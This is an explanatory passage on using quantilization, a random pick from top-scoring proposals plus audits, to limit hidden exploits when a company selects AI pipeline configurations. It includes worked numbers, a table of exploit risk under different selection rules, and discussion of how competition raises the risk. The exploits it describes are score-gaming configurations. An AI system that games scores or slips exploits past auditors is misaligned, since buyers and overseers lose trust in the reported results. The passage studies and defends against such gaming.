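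4. **Set q.** The company scores the same 300 proposals. About two-fifths close 80 tickets per 100 and the rest close 60. The guarantee is 77.5 at q = 0.4 and 70 at q = 0.1, so the company chooses 0.4.
5. **Score a new pool.** The proposer writes proposals until 50 have passed the filter, and the search scores these on copies of the data.
6. **Draw once.** A random number, from a source that nobody in the company controls, picks one of the top 20. Staff audit the pick and redraw only if it fails on the written grounds.
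7. **Record the draw.** The record includes the pool, the scores, the random number, and the reason for any redraw.
8. **Add to the running total.** This selection has a cap of 50/20 = 2.5, so the company enters ln 2.5, or 0.92 nats, along with any allowance for redraws.

The running total tracks the logarithm of the cap rather than the KL divergence, because the cap is what limits rare harm. How the entries combine depends on what the company does next. If it runs an independent search next quarter and replaces the old configuration regardless of score, the new configuration has its own cap of 2.5. If it keeps whichever of the two scores higher, the caps add up to 5. If it uses the old configuration as the starting point for the new search, the caps multiply to 6.25.

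After five searches that each build on the last, the cap is 2.5⁵, or about 98. If 1% of unselected lineages would have ended in an exploit, the bound on the risk is 98%, so the guarantee is nearly useless. The company can instead measure the risk directly by rerunning the whole series of searches many times and auditing the results, or it can go back to the frozen proposer.

### What the company gives up

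The table compares ways of choosing from the same pool of 50 proposals. It assumes that 1% of proposals are exploits, the worst case that the audits don't rule out. For plans that audit the selected proposal, it also assumes that auditors recognize 90% of exploits.

| Rule | Expected score | Chance of an exploit | Problems solved per 100 tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top scorer | 87.9 | 39.5% | 48.4 |
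| Highest scorer that passes an audit | 81.0 | 4.9% | 76.1 |
| Random pick from the top 20 | 79.1 | 2.5% | 76.6 |
| Random pick from the top 20 that passes an audit | 78.7 | 0.3% | 78.4 |

The full procedure lowers the score by 9.2 points but solves 30 more problems. A company could get most of that gain by still choosing the highest scorer and auditing it. If the auditors never missed an exploit, choosing the highest scorer that passes would solve 80 problems, slightly more than the full procedure.

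In a real pool, configurations differ more gradually, and the accuracy lost by picking at random from the top scorers depends on how much they differ. If scores follow a bell curve, a random pick from the top 5 of 50 scores about 0.55 standard deviations below the top scorer on average. Suppose true accuracies have a standard deviation of 3 points and a test on 200 tickets adds error with a standard deviation of 3.2 points. The random pick then loses 2.4 points of measured accuracy but only 1.1 points of true accuracy, because more than half of the top scorer's lead comes from test error.

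MIRI acknowledges that choosing good but not maximal strategies reduces the benefits of capable AI as well as the risks. One objection is that competing teams won't accept even a small loss. On the software-engineering leaderboard discussed earlier, the median new record in 2025 beat the previous one by 0.8 points, so a team that gave up 2.4 points would rarely set a record.

The objection is mostly right about teams that buyers judge by score alone. Even buyers who measure solved problems may not reward caution. About 60% of the pools in the example contain no exploit, and in those the top scorer solves 80 problems per 100 tickets, compared with 78.5 for a random pick from the top 20. A cautious company therefore tends to lose slightly in most comparisons and win by a wide margin in the rest. Competitors who look only at a typical year will conclude that picking the top scorer works better.

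Competition also adds selection. If ten companies each follow the procedure and a buyer chooses the one with the highest score, the cap for the buyer's choice rises from 2.5 to as much as 25. No single company can prevent this, but buyers can, by basing payment on a measure that the pipelines' builders didn't optimize, such as the share of customers who don't contact support again within a month.

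A company can also reduce the score it gives up without waiting for buyers to change. If it cuts k to a quarter of its value, for instance by restricting permissions, the loss √(2k) in the percentile formula halves. Another option resembles what MIRI calls "targeted-impact" quantilization, which requires low impact only in a specified domain. The company could quantilize the settings that affect customers and orders, then choose the highest-scoring values for settings that it believes can't cause hidden harm, such as the number of help articles to retrieve. If that belief is right, the cap on hidden harm still holds and the company gives up less score. If it is wrong, choosing the highest-scoring values for those settings may let the exploit in.
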